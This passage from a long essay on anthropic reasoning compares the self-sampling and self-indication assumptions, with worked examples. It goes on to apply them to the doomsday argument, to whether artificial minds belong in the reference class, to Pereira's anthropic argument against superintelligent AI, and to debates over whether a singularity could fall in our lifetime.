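With 1,000 outsiders in the class, the chance of being in one of the first ten rooms is 10/1,010 on heads and 10/2,000 on tails. A low room number now favours heads by only about 2 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. As the number of outsiders grows, SSA's answers approach SIA's. SSA has no rule for whom to include, and the answer can depend almost entirely on that choice, which is known as the reference class problem. SIA gives 1% and 50% in every row, because n cancels from its formula.

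The essay *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?* shows that the problem also arises over what counts as an observer. In its example, the universe consists of two rooms, and God tosses a coin for each to decide whether to put a girl or a boy in it. You wake up and find that you are a girl. SSA gives a probability of 1/2 that the other person is also a girl. If God creates rocks instead of boys, you could never have found yourself to be a rock, so being a girl no longer favours the world with two girls over worlds with one. Worlds with one girl are twice as probable to begin with, so the probability of a second girl falls to 1/3. If God creates chimpanzees or jellyfish instead, the probability is 1/2 if they belong in the reference class and 1/3 if they don't. SIA gives 1/2 in every case.

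Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, on which reasonable people can also differ. The statistician Radford Neal rejects this comparison in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgment about who counts, which shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about facts. The comparison class problem for AGI is less troubling in this respect, because people who disagree about whether AGI resembles flight or alchemy do disagree about the world.

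Neal also tests a rule by asking whether imagined "companion" observers, who share all your information, would use it to reach the same conclusion as you. In the coin case, suppose there are 1,000 rooms, with a guard outside each one whether or not anyone is inside. A guard who doesn't know the number of the room looks in and finds you. The chance of finding someone is 1% on heads and 100% on tails, so the guard gives heads a probability of about 1%. If your reference class contains only the people the machine created, under SSA you should give heads a probability of 50%. You and the guard would still disagree about the coin after discussing it and agreeing on every fact.

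Under SSA, you and the guard can agree if you both put the guards and the created people in the same reference class. You then both get 1.9%, but that answer depends on how many guards there are. Under SIA, you and the guard agree whether or not you include each other in your reference classes.

Bostrom's own remedy replaces observers with observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's life. Under his rule, you reason as if your present moment were a random one from its reference class, and different moments of your life can have different classes. Your class might contain only moments of not knowing the number before you see it, and only moments of knowing that it is low afterwards. Every moment in each class then fits what you know, so you can answer 1/2 both times. This is consistent with Bayes' theorem because you have changed the class as well as the evidence. But the theorem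 doesn't determine which class is right, and you and the guard still disagree before anyone sees the number.

### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA avoids the reference class problem, but anyone who accepts it may also have to accept the reasoning in Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In 2100, physicists have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which they consider equally plausible. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more probable than the first. SIA implies that the philosopher is right, which Bostrom and Ćirković consider close to a proof that SIA is false.

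In defence of SIA, the physicist Ken Olum accepted the philosopher's reasoning but questioned whether the two theories should start out equal. Suppose a stranger asks for a dollar and promises to return ten tomorrow. Most people would refuse, and they would still refuse if the stranger promised ten million. Someone who maximises expected value can refuse both offers only by thinking the larger promise much less likely to be kept. Olum suggested that a theory might likewise deserve a lower prior the larger the universe it describes. In the story, that would exactly offset the boost from SIA.

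Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer theories with few assumptions rather than theories with little matter, and that cosmologists readily believe in an enormous universe. They also change the story so that Olum's prior makes no difference. Both theories now describe universes of the same size, but one implies a trillion times as many observers in each region. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that the experiment will favour the more populous theory, and loses. Because the experiment has a one in a million chance of giving the wrong result, the philosopher still considers the more populous theory a million times more probable than the other, down from a trillion times, and gladly bets again. A prior that penalised observers instead of space would prevent this, but it would also cancel the boost for populous theories in every other case and leave only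 SSA.

Neal thinks a preference for densely populated universes is less absurd than it sounds, and supports this with a real theory. In 1983 the astronomer L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets like the earth can form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose this region contains a tenth of the stars, and the theory initially seems as plausible as the view that such planets can form anywhere. SIA lowers the theory's probability to 9%, because the theory implies a tenth as many observers. Astronomers then find that the sun lies in the special region. This finding is certain if the theory is true and has a 10% chance if it is false, so the theory's probability returns to 50%. Under SSA, with all planet-dwellers as the reference class, the probability starts at 50% and rises to 91% after the finding.

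To decide between these answers, Neal imagines companions who live inside every star, whether or not it has planets. Those in the sun notice that it has an inhabited planet, which is evidence against Marochnik's theory until they learn where in the galaxy the sun is. They end at 50%, the answer SIA gives. Neal compares them to someone who wonders whether a kind of fish lives only in acidic lakes. Finding the fish in a nearby acidic lake doesn't help, because both hypotheses allow for it. A defender of SSA can still reach 91% by putting the star-dwellers and the planet-dwellers in one class. But if planet-dwellers far outnumber star-dwellers, the star-dwellers must then favour Marochnik's theory from the start, merely because it makes creatures like themselves less rare.

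Neal does not extend this defence to theories that differ in the size of the universe, as in Bostrom's original story. No companion would have an independent reason to prefer the larger universe. He doubts that we have any sound basis for priors about such theories, and points out that supporters of the smaller universe could cancel the larger one's whole advantage by adding a trillion other universes that nobody can observe. He therefore thinks the original story is too unclear to count against SIA.

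SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. The earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as people. If the reference class is all intelligent beings, SSA lowers the odds that bacteria are intelligent by that factor, because if they were, you would almost certainly have been a bacterium. SIA also raises the odds of hypotheses with more observers, which exactly cancels this reduction.

The dispute is about whether existing is like being chosen. An invitation to an experiment of unknown size is good evidence that the experiment is large, because doubling the number of places doubles your chance of getting one. SIA treats existence the same way, as if possible people were waiting for places in the world. Its opponents object that there is no such pool of people, and that nobody could have learned that they did not exist. Ćirković concludes in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that SIA is an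 ad hoc device for escaping the doomsday argument, which infers from SSA that humanity will probably die out sooner than we thought. He adds that rejecting SIA doesn't commit anyone to preferring theories with few observers, since the simplest theory may well imply a great many. The example of the guards answers part of the objection about nonexistence. A guard could have discovered that your room was empty, even though you could not have, and the guard's reasoning leads to the same 1% as SIA.

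### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal would give up both assumptions and condition on all the evidence except "indexical" information, which is about who or where you are in the world rather than what the world contains. Under his method, called full non-indexical conditioning, you condition only on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories.

Let ε be the tiny chance that any one person whose situation fits what you know has all your other memories as well. If there are d such people on hypothesis H, the probability that at least one of them has your memories is:

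P(someone has your memories given H) = 1 − (1 − ε)^d, or about d × ε

In the coin case, before you see your room number, the likelihood is 10ε on heads and 1,000ε on tails, which makes heads about 1% probable. Suppose you then see a low number. Only people in the first ten rooms could have that memory, so the likelihood becomes 10ε either way and heads is 50% probable. SIA gives the same answers, but Neal reaches them without a reference class. Rocks and jellyfish don't affect the result because they could not have had your memories.

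The method requires conditioning on all your memories, including those that seem irrelevant. Neal illustrates this with an experiment that is equally likely to have any number of subjects from 1 to 20. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, 20 subjects become about seven times as probable as one. That can't be right, since you were bound to get some sequence and this one is no evidence about the size of the experiment. Adding your age, hair colour, school and opinion of rice pudding makes the description fit only one person, so 20 subjects become 20 times as probable as one. You would get the same ratio from the fact that the experimenters recruited you, and the coin tosses no longer affect it.

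This works as long as nobody else is likely to have exactly your memories. Neal estimates that a human brain could hold at least 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories, while even a crowded observable universe would contain only about 10^42 observers. If the universe were large enough, or infinite, someone would have your memories under almost any theory, so the fact that someone has them would no longer be evidence for one theory over another.

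Since Neal's method agrees with SIA, it also reaches the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Neal himself gives an uncomfortable example, in which an astronomer calculates from Newton's theory of gravity that the galaxy has a thousand planets like the earth. She thinks it about 9% probable that Einstein's theory would give a different answer, but she repeats the calculation with it anyway and gets a billion. Allowing for a 10% chance of a mistake, she should now consider the two figures about equally probable. Neal's method then multiplies the odds of the larger figure by a million, before she has checked her work. He replies that many other things could also have made our existence more probable, such as life starting easily. This reply works only if something limits how common intelligent life can be, so that these explanations compete and none of them gets the whole factor of a million.

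### Adding a sampling term

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) find Neal's conclusions about life in the universe too strong. Suppose life arises on each suitable planet with some unknown probability, and you consider every order of magnitude of this probability equally likely, down to a very small limit. Under Neal's method, your existence alone makes you 99.9% sure that the probability is above one in a thousand.

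They turn instead to an idea that Neal mentioned and set aside, full indexical conditioning. For a reasoner called Alice, the evidence is now that someone with her memories exists and that she is the one "selected" from all the observers there are:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected given that she exists)

Neal's method supplies the first term, and the second is a sampling term like that of SSA. Brewer and colleagues compare the procedure to running a simulation that may produce living beings and receiving a description of one of them at random. The selection doesn't have to correspond to any real process. If the universe has M observers, the first term is about Mε and the second is 1/M. Their product is about ε for any M of at least 1, so Alice's existence is evidence only that there are some observers. If there are a million suitable planets, her existence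 is evidence against the chance of observers on each being far below one in a million, but it hardly distinguishes a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten.

In the coin case, the likelihood before you see the number is 10ε × 1/10 on heads and 1,000ε × 1/1,000 on tails. These are equal, so heads is 50% probable. After you see a low number, the likelihood is 10ε × 1/10 on heads and 10ε × 1/1,000 on tails, so heads is 99% probable. Neal's method thus reproduces SIA, and full indexical conditioning reproduces SSA. Brewer and colleagues accept that anyone who adopts their method also adopts SSA, but they argue that its reference class problem is only apparent.

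### Wales and the United States

Their main example concerns an Alice who was born in Wales and has spent her life in a prison cell. She has read about countries but never learned their populations. What does her birthplace tell her about the populations of Wales and the United States? Each Welsh person has a chance ε of being exactly like Alice, so the likelihood is:

(Welsh population × ε) × 1 / (Welsh population + US population)

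Apart from the constant ε, this is the Welsh share of the two populations combined. If Alice initially considered every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, she gave Wales a 50% chance of being the larger country. Taking her birthplace into account raises this to 75%. She is badly wrong, and someone from Monaco who reasoned the same way would be even more wrong. Brewer and colleagues reply that any statistical method can mislead people who happen to get unusual data, and that few people are born in Monaco.

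They then widen the reference class to the United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood becomes the Welsh share of this larger total. This equals the Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States, which is the same as before, multiplied by the share of the larger total that lives in those two countries. They conclude that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class that contained only Alice would be too small, because the sampling term would disappear and leave Neal's method.

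The argument holds only if the second factor is unrelated to the first. Suppose Alice, who was born in Wales, learns that the United States has 100 million people and considers it equally probable that Wales has 100 million or 25 million. If the class is these two countries, the Welsh share is 1/2 on the first hypothesis and 1/5 on the second. Her birthplace therefore favours the larger Welsh population by 2.5 to 1, giving it a probability of 71%. Suppose the class also includes 200 million people from the rest of the United Kingdom and North America, whose number she also knows. The Welsh shares become 1/4 and 1/13, the ratio rises to 3.25 to 1, and the probability rises to 76%. As more people from outside Wales are added, the probability approaches 80%. The answers differ even though both classes are large enough by the stated condition and Alice knows the same facts in each case.

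They differ because the number of outsiders is fixed, so a larger Wales increases the share of the wider class that lives in Wales or the United States. If there were always twice as many outsiders as people in the two countries, that share would be 1/3 on both hypotheses and the answer would stay at 71%. An appendix to the paper gives the general formula, which includes an extra term whenever the two factors are related. Brewer and colleagues describe such dependence as "the norm, not the exception". They offer intuitive arguments for their claim and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work. Under their formula, the claim holds only when the extra term is constant.

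In the Welsh example the choice of class changes the answer by a few percentage points, but in the coin example it changes it from 99% to 50.2%. If only a class of everyone who exists counts as large enough, and the number of outsiders is fixed and very large, full indexical conditioning gives nearly the same answers as SIA about any small part of the world, such as the machine's rooms. But when the theories are about the total number of observers, there are no outsiders to add. For the two theories in Bostrom's story, full indexical conditioning gives even odds, while Neal's method favours the more populous one by a trillion to one.

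## The doomsday argument and a future full of artificial minds

SSA counts against any hypothesis on which the people who have lived so far are a tiny part of everyone who will ever live. In the 1990s this worried the Extropians, a group of transhumanists who hoped technology would free people from the limits of biology. Many of them looked forward to a future in which minds descended from ours fill the galaxy.

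The software developer Hal Finney raised the problem on their mailing list in November 1996. In *Midpoint of history?*, Finney (1996) wrote that if each of us is an average sort of person, then about as many people should live after us as before us, and at present population levels that doesn't leave many years. He thought the argument was weak because nobody had picked him at random from history, and he would live through that year in the same way whether or not humanity was about to destroy itself.

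Three weeks later, in December 1996, Finney had read *The End of the World* by the philosopher John Leslie, and he wrote a post defending the reasoning he had rejected. Suppose you know that one blood type predominates in the United States, but not which. If you learn that you are O positive, you would guess that O positive is the common type, even though nobody picked you at random. Now suppose that history has two eras. On one timeline, over 99.99999% of all people are born in the first era, and on the other 60% are. If you find that you were born in the second era, you have strong reason to favour the second timeline. Finney thought a future that fills the galaxy was like the first timeline, because it would make our own position just as unusual.

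Bostrom (1997), in *The Doomsday argument*, reopened the discussion by calling the argument a "potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view".

### The Carter-Leslie argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie developed it. It has four premises:

1. There are rival hypotheses about how many humans will ever live. Ordinary evidence about war, disease and other dangers gives each of them a prior.
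2. Your birth rank, which is your place in the order of all humans ever born, is about 60 billion.
3. You should reason as if you were a random member of all the humans who will ever live. If there will be N of them, your chance of having any particular rank from 1 to N is therefore 1/N.
4. You should update on your birth rank by Bayes' theorem.

*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* compares two hypotheses. In the first, humanity dies out within a century, after 200 billion people have lived. In the second, it colonises the galaxy and the total is 200 trillion. Suppose you give the first hypothesis a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Your birth rank has a probability of 1 in 200 billion under the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion under the second, so it favours the first by 1,000 to 1. The posterior odds are then 1,000 to 9, and the probability of early extinction is about 99%. Any birth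 rank below 200 billion gives the same result.

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, uses a thought experiment of Leslie's to argue that your birth rank can be informative even though every particular rank is improbable. In it, you have amnesia, are locked in a room, and are about to find out when you were born. As with the room numbers in the coin case, a high rank would prove that the larger total is right, so a low one must raise the probability of the smaller total.

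This shows that your credence must change when you learn your rank, but it doesn't show what your credence should have been in the room. In *Reasoning about doom*, Wolfgang Schwarz complains that the usual versions of the argument have so many faults that his philosophy students hardly get to the interesting question of what prior to hold about one's own place in the world.

In *The end is nigh* (1996), Leslie wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and that the doomsday argument and the various dangers together had raised his estimate to 40%. That multiplies the odds by about 13, while a factor of 1,000 would have raised his estimate to 98%. According to Bostrom, Leslie thought the argument loses much of its force if the world is indeterministic, as quantum physics suggests.

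The size of the effect also depends on the prior. Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, imagines a population that grows exponentially until it suddenly ends at 10^d people, with all values of d from 0 to 20 equally probable. Today's population is about 10^10. If we use this only to rule out values of d below 10, the median forecast is 100,000-fold growth before the end. SSA also divides the probability of each value of d by the number of people it implies, which reduces the median forecast to a single doubling. But if all population sizes up to 10^20 were equally probable at the start, nearly all the prior would be on enormous populations, and the median forecast after the SSA update would still be 100,000-fold growth.

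Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, studied priors that fall as a power of the total number of people, N. They found that the doomsday argument changes the expected outcome to an early end only if the prior falls at a rate between 1/N and 1/N². If the prior falls faster, an early end is expected even without the argument, and if it falls more slowly, a large future is expected even with it.

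### How SIA cancels the shift

Under SIA, the odds of 1 to 9 on the smaller total first become 1 × 200 billion to 9 × 200 trillion, or 1 to 9,000. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which brings the odds back to 1 to 9. The probability of early extinction is still 10%, as it was before you considered your own existence.

Kopf and colleagues proved that the cancellation is exact for any prior that allows the calculation. Each hypothesis gains a factor of N because it gives you more chances to exist and loses the same factor because it makes your particular rank less probable:

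P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

They illustrate this with two roads, one with 10 houses and the other with 1,000. You learn that your house is the seventh from the north end of its road. If you picked it at random from all 1,010 houses, it is equally likely to be on either road, because each has exactly one seventh house. If you instead tossed a coin to choose a road and then picked a house at random on that road, the probability that yours is on the short road is 99%. The doomsday argument treats your birth like the second case, as if the road had been chosen first.

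Leslie knew of this reply and made the usual objection to SIA, that it treats us as "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". Kopf and colleagues consider the doomsday argument unnecessary if one starts with the probability that a history contains N people, instead of the probability that it contains N people and you are one of them. The first probability seems to them more basic, and a theory of human history would supply it more directly. They don't claim to have proved the doomsday argument wrong.

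Hanson took their side and reinterpreted the amnesia case. You wake up with a hangover in a hotel room and remember only that you are a musician on tour. One musician in four has a lasting career, but musicians with lasting careers spend three times as long in hotels as the others, so you should give yourself a 50% chance of a lasting career, not 25%. In the same way, someone who has forgotten their birth rank should be more optimistic about humanity than someone who knows it, and learning the rank only removes that extra optimism.

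Bostrom warned against making only one of the two adjustments. Someone who adopts SIA but forgets to update on birth rank would put the odds of a vast future at 9,000 to 1. He compared this to stopping in the middle of a street when either pavement would be safe. Neal's method agrees with SIA and so also removes the doomsday shift, while full indexical conditioning agrees with SSA and keeps it.

### Whether artificial minds count

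Someone who accepts SSA still has to decide what the argument implies about a singularity. Finney had already asked in his first post whether the "end" of humanity might be a transition to a posthuman stage. Hanson wrote to the list in August 1998 that the argument, even if valid, is grounds for predicting "change" and not necessarily "doom", because creatures like us could disappear by having descendants unlike us.

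The table shows how much depends on this under SSA. The 10% prior for 200 billion humans is split equally between extinction and replacement by 200 trillion artificial minds, and the remaining 90% goes to a long human future without such minds.

| Hypothesis | Prior | If only humans count | If artificial minds count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after 200 billion humans | 5% | 49.6% | 98.1% |
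| Replacement of 200 billion humans by 200 trillion artificial minds | 5% | 49.6% | 0.1% |
| 200 trillion humans and no artificial minds | 90% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

If the reference class contains only humans, the doomsday argument makes a singularity in which machines replace us about ten times as probable, because replacement is one way for the series of human births to end early. If the class also includes artificial minds, the same birth rank makes replacement fifty times less probable than it was. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), all three hypotheses keep their prior probabilities whichever class we choose.

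In November 1996, Bostrom reported to the list that Leslie's answer to questions about the reference class was that you may choose any class you like. You can consider your place in *Homo sapiens* if that is what interests you, or your place among all intelligent life that stems from humans. But these two choices give conflicting answers to the same question. Both columns of the table cover the same three hypotheses, and the probability of replacement can't be both 50% and 0.1%.

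In his longer paper, Bostrom accepted only part of Leslie's answer. A class that included oak trees would be too wide, just as one that included rocks would be, but several classes of thinking beings remain plausible: those who are conscious, who are self-aware, who know roughly where they live in history, who could understand the doomsday argument, or who actually think about it. Bostrom found no convincing way to choose among them and suspected there might be no fact of the matter. Two years later he told the list that if biological and "postbiological" minds share a class, our being biological suggests that postbiological minds will not vastly outnumber us. If the two kinds of mind are fundamentally different, he thought, transhumanists might be able to avoid this conclusion.

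Hanson showed the effect of the choice of reference class in a miniature universe with four places and five moments in time. Humans may evolve and quickly die out, displace the other animals and then die out, or become posthumans who spread into space. All you know is that you are a human at the third moment, which fits each history equally well, so without SSA the probability of quick extinction is one third. With humans and posthumans in the reference class, it rises to 68% (Hanson gives 72%, but his fractions come to 68%), and the probability of a posthuman future is 10%. With humans alone, the figures are 60% and 20%, and if monkeys count as well, they are 32% and 26%. Including monkeys lowers the probability of quick extinction because that history is full of them, so humans are rare in it too.

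Hanson suspected that the usual choice of reference class was biased. People like to define "creatures like us" as those about as intelligent as we are or more so. He thought it would be fairer to exclude much cleverer creatures as well as much duller ones, which would remove most artificial minds from the class.

Others count machines as observers without hesitation. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if civilisations commonly build machine intelligences that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer might well be artificial. An essay published by Edge uses this kind of reasoning to forecast that a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of thinking machines is very unlikely to replace us, because we are probably not among the first 0.1% of intelligent objects on Earth, human or artificial. An AI could also apply the argument to itself. *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday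 argument* points out that if the number of AI models keeps growing exponentially, an early model would be exceptionally early among all AIs. Under SSA, it would have to conclude that the growth will probably stop.

In December 1996, Finney tried to describe a populous future compatible with the doomsday argument. He proposed that nearly everyone in the future might be a copy, or a copy of a copy, of someone alive around 2000. They would all remember our time, so it would be no surprise to have lived through it. He wasn't sure this worked, because one could still ask why we find ourselves at this point in our lives and not at a later one, when there are more copies of us. If we sample moments of experience instead of whole lives, most of them would come later, and the problem returns.

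### An argument against superintelligence

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, puts all conscious beings in the reference class and draws a conclusion directly about AI. Pereira starts from Bostrom's version of SSA for observer-moments and weights each moment by how much consciousness it contains, so a moment of a human's life counts for more than one of a mouse's.

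The weighting addresses the problem that other animals far outnumber humans. If every conscious moment counted equally, humans would already be very unusual. Pereira suggests that a human mind may contain so much more experience than an animal's that a random point in the whole of consciousness could still easily fall in a human one. Similarly, a random point on the earth's surface is more likely to fall in water than on land, even though there are more countries than oceans.

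By "superintelligent" Pereira means an AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. If we create one superintelligent AI, many will be created, by us or by other AIs.
2. If there are many, they will account for most of all conscious experience.
3. Superintelligent AIs probably do not account for most conscious experience, because if they did, our own experience would be very untypical.

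The conclusion is that we will probably not create superintelligent AI. Suppose, for example, that such AIs would have 99.9% of all conscious experience and humans the rest, leaving animals aside. The probability that a random point of experience is human is then 0.1% if the AIs ever exist and 100% if they never do. Someone who starts out 90% sure that they will exist ends up only 0.9% sure after taking into account that their own experience is human.

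Pereira extends the conclusion to human-level AI. If AI progress is going to stop before superintelligence, it may also stop before human-level AI. In the same way, learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely to be at least 10 miles long. If half of all roads are shorter than 10 miles, 30% are between 10 and 100 miles, and 20% are longer, then learning that a road is under 100 miles lowers the chance that it is at least 10 miles long from 50% to 37.5%. Pereira adds that the chance of human-level AI could still be over 50%.

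The argument gives some reason to think there is an obstacle to building superintelligent AI, such as extinction or great technical difficulty, but it does not identify the obstacle. Its reference class covers the whole universe, so it bears on how often civilisations like ours build superintelligent AI, and on our own case only as one of them. If most conscious experience elsewhere were human-like whatever we did, our building such an AI would hardly change how typical we are.

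The argument depends on its first premise more than it seems to. Pereira considers that there may be only a few superintelligent AIs, perhaps because people use most of the available computing power for other things, such as simulated worlds. Suppose you give a 20% prior to no superintelligent AI, 20% to a few with a tenth of all conscious experience, and 60% to many with 99.9% of it. After the update, the probability that there will be many falls to 0.2%, while the probability of a few is 47% and of none is 53%. The update almost rules out a world dominated by AI, but it leaves a roughly even chance that superintelligent AI will exist. To conclude that there will be none, rather than just not many, you must already think it very unlikely that there will be just a few. If you give that possibility a prior of only 2%, and give 78% to many, the probability of none rises to 91%.

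Pereira replies that even a few superintelligent AIs might outlast humans and other animals, and so have most of the experience in the long run. A single AI that kept improving itself could do the same. This is plausible if the AIs are free to grow, but whatever kept them few might also limit how long they ran or how large they became.

The second premise assumes that AIs would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle denied that any digital computer could be. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle argued that computers likewise manipulate symbols without understanding them. Pereira answers that single neurons don't understand anything either, but brains are conscious. Searle accepted that the brain is a kind of machine, so people might build a conscious AI along biological lines.

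Pereira is right that the premises need only be plausible to reduce our credence in superintelligent AI, but the reduction may be small. The forecaster who is 90% sure of superintelligent AI might split that probability equally between conscious and unconscious AI. Unconscious AI does not make human experience untypical, so the probability of conscious superintelligent AI falls from 45% to 0.1%, while that of unconscious superintelligent AI rises from 45% to 82% and that of no superintelligent AI rises from 10% to 18%. The forecaster is still 82% sure that superintelligent AI will exist, and has mostly learned that it won't be conscious. Brewer and colleagues observe that under their own method, being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large proportion of all conscious beings. They also note that the hypothesis that best fits this evidence is that you are the only conscious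 being.

The third premise depends on how we weight minds. Suppose there are 10 billion people and one AI with as much consciousness as a trillion people. If each mind counts once, the AI is a negligible part of the class, and we are typical. If we weight minds by their consciousness, the AI has 99% of the total, and we are not typical. Pereira defends weighting by consciousness partly because, without it, a creature with no consciousness would count for nothing while one with a trace of it would count in full.

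But the main reason for the weighting is that the third premise needs humans to be typical, and without the weighting we would not be. A narrower class, such as beings who can understand the question, would also exclude mice, without requiring anyone to measure consciousness. Pereira mentions one candidate measure, the quantity Φ from integrated information theory, but admits that it is an open question whether humans have enough consciousness to make up for the number of animals. If we don't, we are already atypical, and the premise loses its support.

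SIA cancels this argument just as it cancels the original one. Suppose superintelligent AIs would multiply the total amount of consciousness by 1,000. Weighting the hypotheses by that total raises the odds that such AIs will exist by a factor of 1,000, and the fact that we are human lowers the odds by the same factor.

### People who have not been born

*The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the whole procedure. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the humans who will ever live until humanity is extinct, because until then nobody knows who belongs to the group. According to the post, reasoning as if you were such a sample uses information from the future, which violates causality. You can reasonably assume that you are typical of the people alive now, or of everyone who has lived so far, but not of people who may never exist.

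Damien Sullivan made a similar complaint on the Extropians list in 1996. He wrote that we know only that we exist now, and that this is compatible with self-extinction, a singularity, a future like *Star Trek* or an asteroid impact. People could have made the same argument at any earlier time.

Pereira quotes an example that Leslie gave for people who think the unborn can't matter to the argument. An experimenter plans to give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later century. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. You should be 99.9% sure that you are in the later one, because if every recipient bets on the later century, 5,000 will win and three will lose. You might object that if this is the earlier century, the 5,000 don't exist yet, so you could not have been one of them, but that doesn't change how many of the bets win.

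Leslie's example is a good answer to the claim that no one can reason about a group whose members haven't all been born. The three early recipients know the plan, so they should include the later ones in their calculation, and doing so requires no information from the future. The reasoning also doesn't require anyone to draw a sample. Brewer and colleagues point out that in a game show with a prize behind one of three doors, you can give each door a probability of one third without believing that anyone chose the door at random. *Antropocentric Bias* gives a version of the example without observers. If you have a green ball that came from either a small group or a much larger one, you should guess the larger group, because there are more ways for it to have come from there.

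However, the recipients know that there will be 5,000 later emeralds, while we don't know how many people will come after us. To make the cases alike, suppose a later toss of a fair coin decides whether the experimenter gives out the other 5,000. The two rules then disagree, as they did about the machine that creates people. If you learn that you are in the earlier century, you should be 99.9% sure that there will be no more emeralds under SSA, applied to the recipients, but only 50% sure under SIA. The two rules agree in Leslie's original version, so it can't show which is right about humanity.

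Commenters on the post tried to find an everyday case in which the number is unknown. In one, half the shops in a town close at five o'clock and half never close, and every shop numbers its customers from 1 after opening. You walk into a shop at random and get ticket 20. This is evidence that the shop closes, because in one that never does, you would probably have got a much higher number. The inference is sound, but it depends on the fact that you would have been a customer whichever kind of shop you entered. The doomsday argument similarly requires that you would have existed whether humanity turned out to be small or large. SSA in effect grants this and SIA denies it, so the post disagrees with Leslie about that assumption, not about causality.

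The post's own choice of class, everyone who has lived so far, has a different weakness. Bostrom argued in 1996 that you must not define the class by reference to yourself. His example was the class of everyone born on or after your birthday, in which you are bound to be first, so being first is not evidence of anything. Likewise, in the class of everyone born up to now, each new generation is bound to be last. This class avoids the doomsday argument, but it also gives the owner of an emerald no way to bet, because it has three members if the owner lives in the earlier century and 5,003 if the owner lives in the later one.

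The title of the post refers to a joke about a scientist who wonders why we live so early in history. A colleague replies that people ask this question only in the short period after the invention of the scientific method, before anyone has a better answer. The people who ask it correspond to the narrowest reference class on Bostrom's list, those who think about the doomsday argument. If we adopt that class, our early position suggests only that people will soon stop thinking about the argument. It doesn't make a galaxy full of artificial minds less probable, provided those minds have settled the question or lost interest in it.

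## Whether it is improbable that the singularity falls in our lifetime

A more popular argument against a singularity than the doomsday argument is based on the period we live in, not our place in the order of births. History contains many periods and only one of them can be the most important, so ours probably isn't. A singularity would be one of the most important events in history, so it probably won't happen while we are alive.

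In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer assumes that our species, now about 250,000 years old, will last another 50,000. A life of 100 years then covers 0.033% of human history (he mistakenly wrote 0.33%). He accepts that some people must live in special times, but thinks that anyone who believes this of their own time needs extraordinary evidence, because people naturally overrate the importance of the present. In the third century BC, for example, the statesman Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify China was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

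The low prior and the bias toward seeing one's own period as decisive make a stronger argument together than either does alone. If people in ordinary periods often feel that theirs is decisive, the feeling is weak evidence that ours is, and it can't raise a prior of 0.033% by much.

### Three ways to spread an event over history

DeBoer's calculation assumes that a singularity was as likely in a Stone Age century as it is in this one. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), corrected an error in the calculation and then attacked that assumption. He suggested that humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether a warning of American missiles was real. That was within deBoer's lifetime, and it could not have happened in 184,500 BC.

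Alexander instead argues that the probability depends on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so the chance that the largest one in human history falls in a given lifetime is about 0.03%. For the birth of the greatest playwright, it is better to count people, and about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. (DeBoer also cites this figure, to show how few of us live in the present.) For inventions, it is better to measure technological and economic progress. World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's life, so two thirds of all absolute growth happened in those four decades. Alexander prefers to measure growth proportionally, so that every tripling counts the same, which lowers the share to about 20%. A similar calculation for productivity gives 15%, which he adopts as his best guess.

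The 20% figure depends on when the count of triplings begins. One tripling is a fifth of the total only if the economy has tripled five times, or grown 243-fold. If output has grown 10,000-fold since the first humans, it has tripled more than eight times, and the share is 12%.

Alexander then moves from the greatest single advance to the singularity, which he defines, following Hanson, as a jump in growth comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Such a jump has happened twice, so he doubles 15% to get about 30%. The table applies the same step to all three measures, assuming the two events are placed independently.

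| What the events are spread over | Share that falls in one lifetime | Chance that at least one of two events does |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.033% | 0.07% |
| People born | 7% | 14% |
| Proportional growth | 15% | 28% |

Doubling the 15% gives the expected number of revolutions, 0.3, which is slightly higher than the probability of at least one. A more serious problem is that the 15% describes how likely a past revolution was to fall within deBoer's life so far, and we know that neither did. To use it as a forecast, we have to assume that revolutions come at a steady rate per unit of proportional growth, and that the coming decades will bring as much of this growth as the last four. The expected number of revolutions is then 0.3 again, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%.

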